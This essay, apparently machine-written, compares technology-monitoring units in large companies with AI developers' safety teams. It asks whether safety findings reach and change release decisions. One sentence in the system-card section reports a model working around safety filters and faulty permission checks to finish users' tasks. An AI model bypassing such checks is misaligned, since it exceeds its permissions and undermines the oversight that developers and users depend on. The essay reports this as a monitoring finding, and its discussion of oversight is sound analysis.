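# Technology monitoring cut off from corporate strategy, and whether AI safety functions face the same risk

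## What technology monitoring and AI safety teams do, and what it means to be cut off from decisions

Technology monitoring means following chosen fields of technology over time so that a company learns of important changes early enough to act on them. It is part of technology intelligence, the wider job of finding, assessing and passing on information about new technologies to inform a company's decisions. In the 1970s large industrial companies began to set up units for this work, often inside a central research department, and the units themselves are also commonly called "technology monitoring". Many of them achieved little, producing weak recommendations that management did not use. In *Technology intelligence*, a report on 26 large European and North American companies, Lichtenthaler (2006) noted that many past attempts had failed. Researchers traced these problems to research departments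 that had no link to the company's long-term strategy. They divide the history of this work into three generations of practice.

The companies that build the most capable AI models now employ safety teams whose position looks similar. These teams test models for danger, report what they find and give advice, but someone else may decide whether to release the models. Can these teams, like the monitoring units, end up working hard without affecting what the company does?

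### The monitoring unit and its readers

*Principles and Practices of Technology Monitoring* (2001), a manual from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), defines monitoring as analysing trends in a specific field to find technologies with "excellent commercial potential". Scanning is an open-ended search for signs of change anywhere. Forecasting projects a trend forward, and assessment works out what the trend means for one company. Monitoring staff start from a signal, list its possible consequences, choose a few things to watch that would show how fast the technology is moving, and report the results to whoever has to decide. For a large organisation, UNIDO asked for only two executives with an aptitude for the work.

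Technology monitoring teams wrote for readers who worked elsewhere in the company. Ashton (2020), in *Intelligent Technology Scanning*, calls these readers customers and includes among them research managers choosing between technical approaches, executives checking a firm before buying it, and planners who want a long-term view of the market. Ernst (2003), in *Patent information for strategic technology management*, proposed using patent data for much the same purposes, including managing a research portfolio and finding acquisitions that would bring in outside knowledge.

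A good report was short and ended with a recommendation. Ashton gives the example of a rival about to launch a new automation product. A poor report passes on the news and suggests a meeting. A better one fits on a page and gives a likely launch date, the sources, an estimate of how soon customters might leave, and options such as a research programme to leapfrog the rival or more advertising to hold the market for as long as possible.

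Some units were worth their cost. Baxter International, an American medical-products company, set up a Corporate Technology Sourcing department in the 1980s to watch developments around the world. According to *Scientific and technical intelligence* (1993), new products based on what it found brought in $10 million to $15 million, a modest but traceable sum for a company of Baxter's size. Motorola's intelligence department followed shifts in Japanese competitive strategy.

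Deutsche Telekom's monitoring system was well organised but only loosely connected to its readers. *Strategic Foresight in multinational enterprises* (Rohrbeck, Arnold and Heuer, 2007), written by three employees of the company's laboratories, describes three units that scanned for new products, customer needs and technologies, and published reports for the whole group. Readers could not specify what information they wanted or in how much depth, though business units could ask for a workshop or an interview. One periodical report went as high as the chief technology and marketing officers, but a report can reach that level without answering a question anyone there has. Still, at least one workshop that drew on two of the units' reports led to a research project and two prototypes, one of them a phone service for people going to parties together.

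According to UNIDO, firms have always struggled with communication between research staff and the people who handle business and financial strategy. It advised large organisations to keep technology monitoring close to the committee that makes strategic decisions and out of the business units, which plan for the short term.

### The safety function at an AI developer

An AI developer's safety function is the people and committees who test models for danger, report what they find and advise on safeguards and release. When the main developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) release a model, they usually publish a system card, a long document on how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a fairly representative account of this work.

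Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests, and outside testers ran some. The tests covered the finished model, snapshots from its training, and a "helpful-only" version that shows what the model can do without safeguards. Staff compared the results with the danger thresholds in the company's own written policy. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

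Based on that judgment, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with some of the blocks relaxed, and Anthropic limits direct access to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic had made the same split with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing the model's powerful capabilities. Safety staff also monitor what a model does when the company's own employees use it. In fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 outputs they monitored, they found that the model had worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task.

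OpenAI does similar work. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the cybersecurity capability level it calls Critical. Before the release, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that only a group of testers would have the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities at first. Safety staff also measure more ordinary things, such as how consistently the model keeps to age-appropriate limits with users under 18 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*).

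In these cases the findings influenced who got which version and with which safeguards. That is probably a larger effect than most monitoring reports had, but it is unclear from these cases what the companies would have done if a finding had pointed towards not releasing any version.

### Decoupling, and how a finding takes effect

Decoupling is a gap between a unit's official purpose and its effect on what the organisation does. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, take the idea from organisation theory and illustrate it with a school. The principal introduces a formal scheme to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. If they ignore it, the school has policy-practice decoupling, in which a rule or a unit exists on paper but nobody follows or heeds it. The same happens at an AI developer if staff skip a required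 test. In means-ends decoupling, people follow the rule but it doesn't achieve its purpose, as when staff run every required test and the tests miss the danger.

"Cut off" can mean a failure at any of four steps between a finding and a decision. The finding must be sound, it must reach the decision-maker in time, the decision-maker must have reason to heed it, and the decision must change. The examples that follow are invented.

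A safety team's findings can be unsound even when everything else works. Suppose testers give a model twenty minutes and no tools to break into a practice network. The model fails, the testers report that it lacks the ability, and management releases it based on their report. A month later, a customer gives the same model a week and a full set of tools, and it breaks in. Management listened to the safety team, but their close connection only meant the mistake reached the release decision sooner.

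A more mundane problem, and probably a common one, is that findings arrive after the decision has been made. For example, a glassmaker's monitoring unit might finish an excellent study of a new coating in November, a month after the board settled next year's research budget. A competitor could hold the patents by the time the budget reopens.

The decision-maker also needs a reason to act on a warning. Suppose that three weeks before a launch, a safety team correctly reports that a model sometimes gives usable advice on making a poison. The head of product reads and understands the report, but she has nothing to gain from acting on it and will lose her bonus if a rival launches first. The test results leave some room for argument, so she orders a second round of tests, to run after the launch.

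Decision-makers may accept a finding without changing their decision. For example, the directors of an engine company might formally agree that electric motors will replace their main product. But if the company's divisions share out the research money among themselves, and each asks for what it got last year, the budget will stay the same.

These failures can look identical from outside, because in each case a report exists and the company did what it would have done anyway. But they need different fixes. Better tests would not help the engine company, and a seat on the board would not have fixed the twenty-minute trial. An unchanged decision also doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Decision-makers can hear a sound finding in time, weigh it fairly and go ahead because the finding was reassuring or the risk was worth taking.

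### Reporting, advising and stopping

Units also differ in what they may do with a finding. The weakest power is to report it to others, as Deutsche Telekom's scanning units did when they published for the whole group. A unit with an advisory role can also recommend what to do, but someone else decides. A unit with stop authority can halt or delay a training run, an internal use or a release without having to persuade anyone.

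The words about persuasion matter most, because an adviser depends on the decision-maker having some reason to listen. A safety team with the authority to stop a release could have held back the model that gave advice on poison, whatever the head of product stood to lose. It would still have approved the model that failed the twenty-minute trial, because the power to stop a release does not make a finding any sounder. People who hold this power may also not use it if they fear for their jobs. Advisers whom managers trust can have more influence than their formal position suggests.

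Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% reported having made recommendations that were not implemented. An auditor with one such case in a career would count toward the 80%, so the figure doesn't measure the share of recommendations that were not implemented, but it does suggest that the experience is common.

The question of whether technology monitoring teams should have the authority to stop a project hardly came up. UNIDO expected monitoring experts to influence decisions as advisers, by relating their results to business opportunities. This works well when they have an opportunity to offer.

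### The main reason to doubt the comparison

Technology monitoring looked for things the company wanted to know, including commercial opportunities, which safety staff often can't offer. UNIDO's definition of monitoring includes commercial potential, and Ashton has intelligence staff choose their topics partly by interviewing the company's leaders. A safety finding may be a reason to release a product later, release a weaker one, or not release at all, even though the company wants to go ahead. Managers who ignored a good monitoring report were failing to serve their own company's interest, and better communication could plausibly fix that. It may not help with managers who ignore a safety finding, because they may already fully understand it.

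Monitoring also brought bad news, and UNIDO lists the threats of inaction among the things it should reveal. But a warning that digital cameras will ruin the film business helps the film company if its managers believe it. With a safety finding, the harm may fall on people outside the company, while the company bears the burden of acting on it. The usual remedy for monitoring was to bring the unit closer to strategy. This difference makes that remedy much less obviously right for safety, because people who share management's goals may also come to share its reluctance to hear bad news. Safety teams do have the advantage that a planned release gives them a particular decision to inform by a set date, whereas management could always put off a study about the next decade. So the comparison may hold for some of the four links and fail for others.

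The evidence on this comes from company case studies, studies of firm performance, theory, written rules, interviews, individual release decisions, other industries and outside reviews. No single kind is enough on its own, because rules show who may decide but not whose view prevails, one release may not be typical, and people tend to overrate the influence of their own work. This last problem is not new. *Corporate Foresight* (Rohrbeck, 2011) reviewed 14 empirical studies of companies' efforts to look ahead, and only two of them had questioned the managers who were supposed to use the results.

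## Case studies of technology monitoring in large companies: the three generations

The idea that technology monitoring went through three generations comes largely from Eckhard Lichtenthaler's *Third generation management of technology intelligence processes* (2003). In his account, when a company had no long-term research plan, it had little use for reports about the long term, and its monitoring unit struggled to know what to report.

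### The companies Lichtenthaler studied

Lichtenthaler, who worked at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology (ETH) in Zurich, used exploratory case studies to examine how each company monitored technology, without a fixed hypothesis to test. His *The choice of technology intelligence methods in multinationals* (2005) covered 25 leading European and North American companies that made drugs, telecommunications equipment, or cars and machinery. His 2006 paper on 26 companies offered "further results", so the two samples probably overlap almost completely and should not be added together. His *Technological change and the technology intelligence process* (2004) presented a single case. ETH accepted a thesis on the same kind of company, *Organisation der Technology Intelligence*, in 2000, so some of the fieldwork may well date from the 1990s.

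In the 2006 paper he described how managers decided what they needed to know, and how staff gathered the information, assessed it and passed it to decision-makers. He also described the roles of dedicated units and expert networks at each step, and examined two companies' arrangements in detail.

Majidfar, Taghva and colleagues (2013), in *Implementing High-Technology Intelligence at National Level Organizations*, cite four studies published between 1972 and 1985. They conclude that only a few companies monitored technology systematically in the 1970s and 1980s, and that these attempts failed "quite often". They give no failure rate, and a study from 1972 is little evidence about the 1980s. It seems safe to say that failure was common, but not how common.

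### The model of research management

Lichtenthaler's three generations build on *Third Generation R&D* (1991), a business book by Roussel, Saad and Erickson, who were senior consultants at the firm Arthur D. Little. They described three ways for a company to manage its research and development, and wanted managers to adopt the most recent.

In first-generation management, companies treat research as an overhead, like heating. According to TU Delft's *Abstract Third Generation R&D*, a summary of two of the book's chapters, general managers take little part in choosing projects, and their only real decision is whether to approve next year's budget. The researchers decide what to work on and so, in effect, what the company's future will look like. Whether their results are useful to the business is partly luck. Roussel and colleagues called this the "strategy of hope" and placed it in the 1950s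 and 1960s, when companies spent lavishly on research in the vague expectation that something good would come of it.

In second-generation management, the research department treats the business units, which are divisions with their own products and customers, as its customers. Managers try to measure the results of research in numbers. Work on small improvements to existing products moves to the business units, while fundamental and radical research tends to stay in the centre. Each project now has some strategy behind it, but the company does not yet have a plan for its research as a whole.

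In the third generation, general managers and research managers build a single portfolio of projects across all the divisions and jointly decide what to research, when, why and how much to spend. This needs the support of senior management, because nobody else has the authority to move money and people across the whole company. Both sides also have to overcome some reluctance. Top managers fear that giving researchers directions will stifle their creativity, and research managers find it hard to connect their science to the company's business concerns.

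### Monitoring inside the central research department

Companies that managed research as an overhead put their monitoring units in the central research department. Majidfar and colleagues note that early writers on the subject recommended a central unit. But the department had few links to the rest of the company, and the monitoring staff largely had to decide for themselves what to monitor. According to Lichtenthaler's 2003 paper, their recommendations were poor and badly presented, and had little effect on how the company allocated its money.

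An invented company that makes bathroom scales shows how this might happen. In 1975, every scale it sells uses a steel spring. A monitoring specialist in the central laboratory notices that small electronic sensors are getting cheaper. She writes forty pages on their physics and recommends that the company keep following the field. The laboratory's director finds the report interesting, but the general managers never see it. Even if they did, they could only approve or refuse the research budget as a whole. The next year, the company funds the same six spring projects.

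Her recommendation is weak, but it's hard to see how she could have written a strong one. To propose spending a tenth of the research budget on sensors, she would need to know whether the company means to stay in scales, what price it wants to compete at and which projects it could drop. Nobody has decided any of this. Her advice was weak and managers ignored it for the same reason, and more attentive managers would not have been enough to fix either problem. A safety team has a similar problem deciding what to test if it doesn't know which customers will get a model or which tools the model will have.

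Another explanation for the weak advice is that the staff weren't very good at the job. Rohrbeck cites a benchmarking study of 24 companies, most of them large, in which Bondu (2001) attributed the failure of monitoring systems largely to the staff's lack of the necessary skills and to the absence of any measure of success. Both explanations could be true, since a company that sees monitoring as an overhead is unlikely to assign its best people to it.

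Roussel and colleagues placed the "strategy of hope" in the 1950s and 1960s, but companies set up most of these units in the 1970s. Presumably many companies changed later than the consultants' dates suggest and added the new units to departments that were still run in the old way.

### Monitoring for the business units

When research departments began to treat the business units as customers, monitoring specialists did the same. This was an improvement, since people outside the laboratory were now asking for information. But the business units asked short-term questions because they had products to sell this year and next, and corporate strategy still gave no guidance about the long term. The specialists also collected and analysed information by a tightly controlled routine, which, in Lichtenthaler's account, limited how much they could achieve.

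Suppose the scale company has reorganised by 1985. Its household division, now the laboratory's main customer, asks for a cheaper spring. The monitoring specialist finds a new steel supplier, which saves the division money. She also reports that a rival has built a working scale with an electronic sensor. The division's managers believe her, but a sensor scale would take five years to develop, the cost would come out of their own budget, and they have a profit target for December. They decline to fund it, and the specialist has no one else to ask.

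This is roughly what Lichtenthaler thought happened to emerging technologies in this period. The companies had not planned for them and were not receptive to recommendations about them, even though the recommendations might now be good. Rohrbeck's list of known reasons for missed warnings includes two that fit the scale company and don't require anyone to be stupid or dishonest. The first is that companies tie their strategic planning to the financial year, which is too short for a timely response to a large change. The second is that middle managers filter information to protect their own business unit.

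Roussel and colleagues identified another problem, which the TU Delft summary calls a market gap. Marketing staff generally have little idea what customers will need in five years, and researchers have little direct access to market information. A monitor who reports that a technology will be ready in five years therefore can't find anyone to confirm that people will want to buy it, and the business unit can always reasonably reply that no customer has asked for it.

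A safety team that takes its questions from the product teams could drift in the same direction. It would probably get very good at solving problems that annoy customers, such as a model that refuses harmless requests, but get less support for work on dangers that no customer has encountered yet.

### Shared decisions and the monitor as coordinator

In Lichtenthaler's third generation, corporate management and technology management jointly decide both the strategy and the content of research. They treat the lack of information about future markets as an opportunity for long-term projects instead of a reason to wait. People across the company share the monitoring that one unit used to do, and specialists coordinate them. Majidfar and colleagues describe three forms this can take: a permanent unit, temporary projects on a particular technology, and informal contacts between experts. Companies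 often use all three at once.

At the scale company, the head of research, the division managers and the finance director would now agree the research plan together. The specialist, who used to write her recommendation alone in the laboratory, would bring in an engineer from a sensor manufacturer and ask the household division's sales manager to estimate what people would pay for an electronic scale. The group would then drop two spring projects and fund the sensor. The sales manager would find this conclusion hard to dismiss, because it would rest partly on his own estimate. Rohrbeck's review of earlier research supports this joint approach. Several of the studies he cites found that such work succeeds only when experts and decision-makers both take part.

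This remedy, shared ownership of the decision, gave monitors influence but no power to overrule anyone. A veto would have been of little use to them, because monitoring reports mostly recommended starting something, such as a research programme or a new product, and blocking one programme does not start another. At the scale company, for example, the specialist could not have obtained a sensor by vetoing every spring project on the list.

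A veto is more useful to safety staff, who often want the company to wait. If joint planning lets the people who want to release a model help decide which tests count, they will accept the results more easily, but the tests may also be less of a check on them. Still, the history of monitoring suggests involving decision-makers early enough that they understand what a test measures.

Lichtenthaler reports that only a few companies had reached this stage by 2003, while others were gradually moving towards it. This generation therefore has the shortest history of the three, although he recommends it.

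### Doubts about the evidence

Lichtenthaler chose leading multinationals, so his sample could not include a company that planned its research jointly and failed anyway. Such a case would count against his conclusion. Success may also have come before joint planning. A profitable company can afford to pay people to think about the next decade and can let division managers spend days in planning meetings.

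Case studies like these also depend on what people remember. Staff describing the 1970s about twenty years later would often be repeating what older colleagues told them, and people who work in a newer system have some reason to describe the old one as hopeless. They are likely to describe the newer system too favorably, because staff tend to overrate their own influence. Rohrbeck tried to correct for this in his own study of 19 multinationals by also interviewing 42 people who used the results.

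The number of generations is partly a matter of taste. Rothwell (1994), in *Towards the Fifth-generation Innovation Process*, counted five generations of innovation management. Rohrbeck reproduces a four-generation scheme by Van der Duin and Den Hartigh, running from technology forecasting in the 1950s and 1960s to work in networks from the 1980s onwards. In their scheme, market demand was already driving innovation by the 1970s, whereas in Lichtenthaler's account monitoring units were only starting out in central laboratories at that time. Real companies surely did not fit any of these schemes neatly, and one company could easily have had an isolated laboratory, a customer-minded division and a joint planning committee in the same year.

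Lichtenthaler himself argued in the 2005 paper that the right monitoring methods depend on a company's situation. This does not quite fit a history in which every company goes through the same stages. A drug company that waits ten years for a product may need to monitor technology differently from a telephone maker that releases a new model every year.

The case studies are decent evidence that monitoring can fail in these particular ways, and their explanations are plausible enough to expect them to apply to other advisory units. But the studies are poor evidence of how often each failure occurred, and they can't establish that joint planning made companies more successful. Researchers later tried to measure that effect directly.

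### Kodak's warning about digital photography

Better communication helps only if a good warning makes a difference once it reaches top management. The best-known company where such a warning reached the top is Eastman Kodak, the American firm that dominated amateur photography for about a century.

In August 1981 Sony demonstrated a prototype electronic camera in Tokyo. Around that time, one of the largest retailers that developed film for Kodak's customers asked Vincent Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, whether to worry about digital photography. According to *How Kodak Failed* (2018), which retells Barabba's own story, Kodak's chief executive supported a very extensive study in response. Barabba compared film and digital photography on their core technologies and how quickly people were likely to adopt them. He concluded that digital photography could replace film and that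 Kodak had about ten years to prepare.

Barabba believes Kodak wasted the warning. Barabba (2022), in *To Illustrate How a Decision Process Should Work*, blamed strongly held assumptions about the value of staying with the existing business. Barabba (2018), in *Learning by revisiting assumptions*, argued that an approach based on learning and adaptation might have helped the company avoid bankruptcy. He is not neutral, since he ran the study and both pieces promote his own decision-making method.

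But other evidence suggests that Kodak knew. For *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) studied Kodak's internal documents and interviewed 27 of its main decision-makers. They found that Kodak was forecasting as early as 1978 that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s, and digital cameras did first outsell film cameras in 2002. An executive who joined in 1997 also recalled, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, that senior leaders were well aware of the threat.

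Accounts differ on what Kodak did with this knowledge. *Festschrift*, an article on the history of Kodak's research laboratories, describes a conservative management that responded sluggishly to new opportunities and kept relying on film. Rohrbeck also thought that Kodak reacted only once other companies had begun to develop the market. Kodak's early work on digital cameras partly supports this view. Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built a portable digital camera in 1975 and presented it to senior managers several times. Kodak patented the camera but did not sell it. It was expensive and took poor pictures, and managers doubted that people wanted to look at photographs on a television.

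Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, dispute the idea that Kodak stood still. In 1986 the company built the first image sensor with more than a million pixels. In 1991 it released a digital camera for professionals, priced at $20,000 or more, and it had sold 974 cameras in that series by 1994. It held the largest share of the American digital camera market in 2004 and 2005. Kodak's losses also indicate that it acted on the warning about digital photography. One Wall Street analyst complained about its "10-year panic in electronic photography", which he thought was causing operating losses of $200 million to $400 million a year.

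Vinokurova and Kapoor's account of whether Kodak acted is more convincing than the usual story. Their interviewees had their own reasons to remember having tried hard, but the products and the losses are on record. Barabba's complaint holds up better as a criticism of how Kodak acted. The company put a lot of effort into products that kept film at the centre, such as the Photo CD of 1992, which let customers take pictures on film and receive digital copies on a disc. This made sense at the time, because a frame of ordinary film held the equivalent of about 10 million pixels, while Sony's prototype recorded about 280,000.

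Film was also so profitable that almost any other business looked poor by comparison. In their 2022 paper, Vinokurova and Kapoor found that until the late 1990s Kodak's leaders judged digital projects partly by whether they could match film's profits, and none could. Meanwhile, film sales kept growing, which made the threat look less urgent than the forecasts implied. When the mass market for digital cameras arrived, many competitors entered and prices fell. Kodak's digital photography business did not break even until 2003. As film sales shrank, the company could not cut its factory costs fast enough, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

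Kodak's monitoring did well on the test of the four links. The finding was sound, it reached the chief executive about twenty years before digital cameras outsold film, and the company changed its spending, though perhaps not by enough or in the best direction. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that nobody listened. Likewise, an AI release that causes no visible harm doesn't show that anyone took the safety team's advice.

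Kodak's managers had also been reading about markets other than digital photography. An Arthur D. Little forecast of a $23 billion market for biotechnology by 2000 helped draw them towards medicine, and in 1988 they bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion, mostly with borrowed money. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, recalled that Kodak then had three great businesses, in chemicals, photography and drugs, and that all of them needed capital. Only film was generating much cash, and not enough for all three. Kodak sold the drug businesses in 1994 to concentrate on photography.

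## Studies of whether linking foresight to strategy pays

If Lichtenthaler was right about why monitoring units failed, companies that connect this work to their strategy should do better than companies that don't. A single case like Kodak can't show whether this is true, so researchers turned to larger samples. By then many of them called the work corporate foresight, a broader term that also covers changes in customers, politics and competitors. Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, define it as practices that enable a firm to reach "a superior position in future markets". That nearly makes it true by definition that foresight helps firms, since it excludes practices that don't.

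### Three roles for foresight staff

Rohrbeck and Hans Georg Gemünden, a professor of innovation management in Berlin, published an article in 2011 on what foresight staff did for new products at the 19 multinationals Rohrbeck had studied. They drew on 107 interviews, including the 42 with people who used the foresight results, and described three roles. An initiator brings researchers something new to work on, such as an unmet customer need. A strategist helps managers decide which businesses and products to invest in. An opponent challenges projects already under way.

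Volkswagen's project in Los Angeles is a good example of the strategist role. American sales were falling, so the company moved 23 managers there for 18 months, where they spent days at a time living with customers' families. They concluded that Volkswagen's cars mostly missed the parts of the market with the highest demand, and the company introduced three new models. The team came from research, sales, marketing and other departments, so the people who gathered the findings worked alongside those who would have to act on them. But Rohrbeck reports in his book on the same companies that employees disagreed about whether the project was worth its cost.

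Rohrbeck and Gemünden could not tell whether formally linking foresight to decisions worked better than just circulating the findings, though the history of monitoring might suggest that it would. Most companies that relied on initiators connected them to the official process for choosing projects, while two only sent their findings round by intranet, mailing list and printed report. A formal link ensures that somebody evaluates an idea, but the people who approve projects may still find it unattractive. A mailing list reaches more people, but none of them has to respond.

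Rohrbeck also found no best practice for linking foresight to strategy. Managers wanted facts and forecasts, but foresight staff gave them uncertainty and extra options, which left some executives less comfortable with their final decisions. Companies were reasonably good at spotting and interpreting change, so he thought the main obstacle was the inertia and ignorance of top and middle managers. Like the earlier studies he cites, he recommended involving those managers in foresight work. At one energy equipment maker, the executive board asked consultants to study a promising field and discussed the results with them in a workshop. The company then founded a business unit that became highly successful, but had not repeated the exercise in that form.

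One company in the sample did well without a foresight unit. This American firm, more than 150 years old, expected every employee to watch for changes outside the company, and its chief executive backed a programme for starting new businesses. One employee said that if the head of a business unit refused to help with the programme, he would suggest that the head explain the refusal to the chief executive. Other companies may therefore have lacked the backing of someone powerful, which a formal reporting line doesn't provide.

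### The opponent

The opponent role is the closest to a safety reviewer's, because both may involve telling a team what is wrong with a project it has already spent months on. In the companies Rohrbeck and Gemünden studied, opponents questioned assumptions about customers, technology and regulation that everyone inside took for granted. They also looked for outside events that could ruin a product. One interviewee gave the example of a study proving that mobile phones cause cancer, and treated this danger to health as a danger to the business model, because it would end the company's business.

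One company employed six people full-time, mainly to challenge its project teams. They went to presentations of new projects, milestone meetings and review workshops, and told the teams what rivals were doing or what was already on sale elsewhere. Such challenges could lead a company to adjust a project, or to cancel it if it seemed unlikely to produce a competitive product. The six appear to have been only advisers. People in this role could still have a large effect, and one interviewee recalled that foresight had led the company to switch to smaller engines when "everyone was saying we were crazy".

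Rohrbeck and Gemünden did not compare the cases in which teams accepted a challenge with those in which they refused it, though such a comparison would be very useful. They recommend face-to-face workshops because both foresight managers and the employees who used the results rated the workshops successful. Regular attendance at milestone meetings probably helped too, since teams are already reviewing their plans then.

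This evidence is weak, and the good ratings could easily come from a few people. Only 51 of the 531 interview passages that the researchers sorted by role concerned the opponent role. Nineteen of the 42 users worked at Deutsche Telekom, whose laboratories paid for the research, and 13 of the 19 companies supplied one user or none.

The evidence is somewhat better on whether a project can still change once it has started. Jissink, Schweitzer and Rohrbeck (2019), in *Forward-looking search during innovation projects*, examined 159 projects in Danish manufacturing. Projects were more innovative when their teams kept looking ahead during development. The size of the benefit depended on how the company had planned the project and whether it had spare resources, but not on industry concentration. The researchers advise companies to leave room in the plan and the budget for adjustments. This makes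 sense because a team with a fixed launch date and no money left may be unable to act on objections it agrees with. The same problem would arise if a safety reviewer arrived three weeks before a release.

### Preparedness in 2008 and profits in 2015

Rohrbeck and Kum tried to find out whether foresight makes companies more successful. In the autumn of 2008 they invited 467 firms to take part, concentrating on European multinationals that already practised foresight, and 83 gave usable answers. A manager at each firm answered 35 questions about its foresight and ten about how complex and changeable its surroundings were. The researchers then assessed each firm's "future preparedness" by comparing the quality of its foresight, which they called its maturity, with how much foresight it needed.

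The 35 questions covered three activities: noticing change, working out what it means, and trying out a response, for example with a prototype. Rohrbeck and Kum averaged the answers for each activity on a five-point scale and converted the average to a level from 1 to 4. An average below 2 gave level 1, an average from 2 up to 3 gave level 2, and so on. They scored complexity and volatility in the same way, and combined the levels like this:

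- maturity = the lowest of the three activity levels
- need = the higher of the complexity and volatility levels

Suppose a toy company averages 4.2 for noticing change, 3.1 for interpreting it and 2.4 for trying out responses. Its levels are 4, 3 and 2, so its maturity is 2, even though it notices change well. If its market is simple (level 1) but changes quickly (level 3), it needs level 3 foresight, one level more than it has. Rohrbeck and Kum called such a firm "vulnerable". In 2008 only 36% of the firms had foresight that matched their need.

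Seven years later, the researchers looked up the profitability (before interest, taxes and depreciation) of 70 of the firms and the market value of the 42 that were publicly traded. The table combines figures from their paper with a fuller breakdown from a talk Rohrbeck (2018) gave that August.

| Group in 2008 | Foresight compared with need | Average profitability in 2015 | Average change in market value, 2008 to 2015 |
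|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Equal | 16% | +75% |
| Vulnerable | One level too low | 10% | +38% |
| In danger | Two or more levels too low | 9% | −1% |
| Neurotic | Too high | 10% | −6% |
| All firms | | 12% | +25% |

Vigilant firms also did well against direct competitors. They made up 63% of the firms in the most profitable fifth of their industries and 24% of those in the least profitable fifth.

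The poor results of the "neurotic" firms would be surprising if more foresight were always better. In an article published by EDHEC, a French business school, Rohrbeck suggested that companies that focus too much on the future lose touch with the present. The results could also be due to chance, because there were so few such firms.

### What could explain the difference

The differences are large, but Rohrbeck and Kum did not run statistical tests on them. They counted any difference above 15% as significant, but that threshold does not show how often chance would produce such a difference. With 42 firms in four groups, at least one group had ten or fewer. In a group of ten, two firms that nearly quadrupled in value would raise average growth to 75% even if the other eight grew by only 25%.

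In the 2008 figures, the most profitable firms were less well prepared than the least profitable ones. This counts against the simplest version of the worry that firms practise foresight because they are already rich enough to afford it. Rohrbeck and Kum speculate that successful firms saw no need to prepare. They cite Chen's *Determinants of Firms' Backward- and Forward-Looking R&D Search Behavior* (2008), which found that American manufacturers spent more on research when they expected returns to fall short of their aspirations.

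Firms that have an unusually bad year tend to do better afterwards, whatever their managers do, and firms that have an unusually good one tend to do worse. The vigilant firms started from a weaker position, so some of their improvement was to be expected. But recovery alone should only have brought them back to the average, and they finished above it. Something else probably helped them, though it need not have been foresight. A capable chief executive or patient shareholders could produce both careful preparation in 2008 and high profits in 2015.

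The sample also over-represents survivors. The researchers could not get profit figures for 13 of the 83 firms, some of which may have gone bankrupt or merged with a larger company. The table understates the value of foresight if badly prepared firms failed more often, but overstates it if well-prepared firms failed because they bet on changes that never happened.

The questionnaire is the biggest weakness for judging whether a link to strategy matters. Only six of the 35 questions asked whether foresight had links to other parts of the company, and only one of those was about strategic management. Rohrbeck and Kum combined these answers with the rest, so a high score could reflect good links, good scouts or both. Their results are some evidence that having enough foresight of all kinds is associated with later success, but they don't isolate the connection that Lichtenthaler thought decisive.

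Rohrbeck and Kum's short case histories come closest to showing whether linking foresight to strategy pays. Most of the ten successful vigilant firms had connected foresight to research, marketing or strategic decisions. Five firms that did badly had weak foresight in 2008, but only one, an aircraft manufacturer, clearly resembled the old monitoring units. It gathered information but did not systematically use it in strategic decisions, and the researchers saw little result beyond the documents. The other four had barely looked ahead at all. Rohrbeck and Kum picked firms that fitted their prediction, so these cases can illustrate it but can't test it.

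Both researchers also had a professional interest in the answer. Kum was a manager at the consulting firm Deloitte, where he helped companies set up trend scouting. Rohrbeck had devised the scale that the study used to measure foresight. In *Foresight in Networks*, Rohrbeck's former doctoral student Heger (2021) thanked him for his trust in founding "our company", which Heger described as closely tied to their joint interest. These interests make an independent replication more valuable, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

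### Later studies

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication as of 2026, but some later work points in the same direction. Polier (2019), in *Forward-looking External Search as a Driver for Innovation*, studied large firms that spend heavily on research and found that searching widely outside the firm generally strengthened foresight's contribution to innovation. The effect depended on the firm's capacity for exploratory learning, its ability to take in and use knowledge that is new to it. This fits the idea that information helps only companies that can use it.

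*The Impact of Strategic Foresight on Innovation* (Linares-Barbero and De La Vega, 2025) reviews 46 articles and describes the research as inconsistent, with little understanding of how foresight affects innovation.

Researchers mostly asked managers for their impressions of foresight during the COVID-19 pandemic, although the pandemic might have provided a natural test of its value. *Corporate foresight in light of the COVID‐19 pandemic* (Schropp, Schwarz and Buder, 2024) analyses interviews with 23 managers at large American and European companies. Twelve said that their companies now considered foresight or thinking about the future more relevant. Two seemed closer to resigned, one of them because predictions had turned out to be wrong anyway. The paper also cites a survey in which respondents from companies with more mature foresight felt that the pandemic had affected their companies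 less, though managers who had invested in foresight may have been inclined to feel that way.

### When a good result costs the company money

These studies all measure foresight by its effect on the company. This is a poor test for a safety team, because its good advice may lower revenue.

Suppose two AI developers each train a model that can help people break into hospital computers. One takes its safety team's advice and spends four months adding safeguards, while the other releases its model without them. Seven years later the second developer may well be more profitable, especially if nobody ever traced an attack back to its model. By Rohrbeck and Kum's measures, the first developer's safety team would look like a waste of money. Asking the first developer's product team wouldn't help much either, because it lost four months and is unlikely to rate the safety review a success.

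Profit figures therefore can't show whether a safety team works, but they may indicate how willing managers will be to listen to one. If Rohrbeck and Kum are roughly right, companies had a strong financial reason to invest in foresight, yet 48% of those in their sample had less of it than they needed. A safety team that can't promise higher profits will probably find it harder to get managers to listen, unless regulators, customers or courts make an unsafe release expensive.

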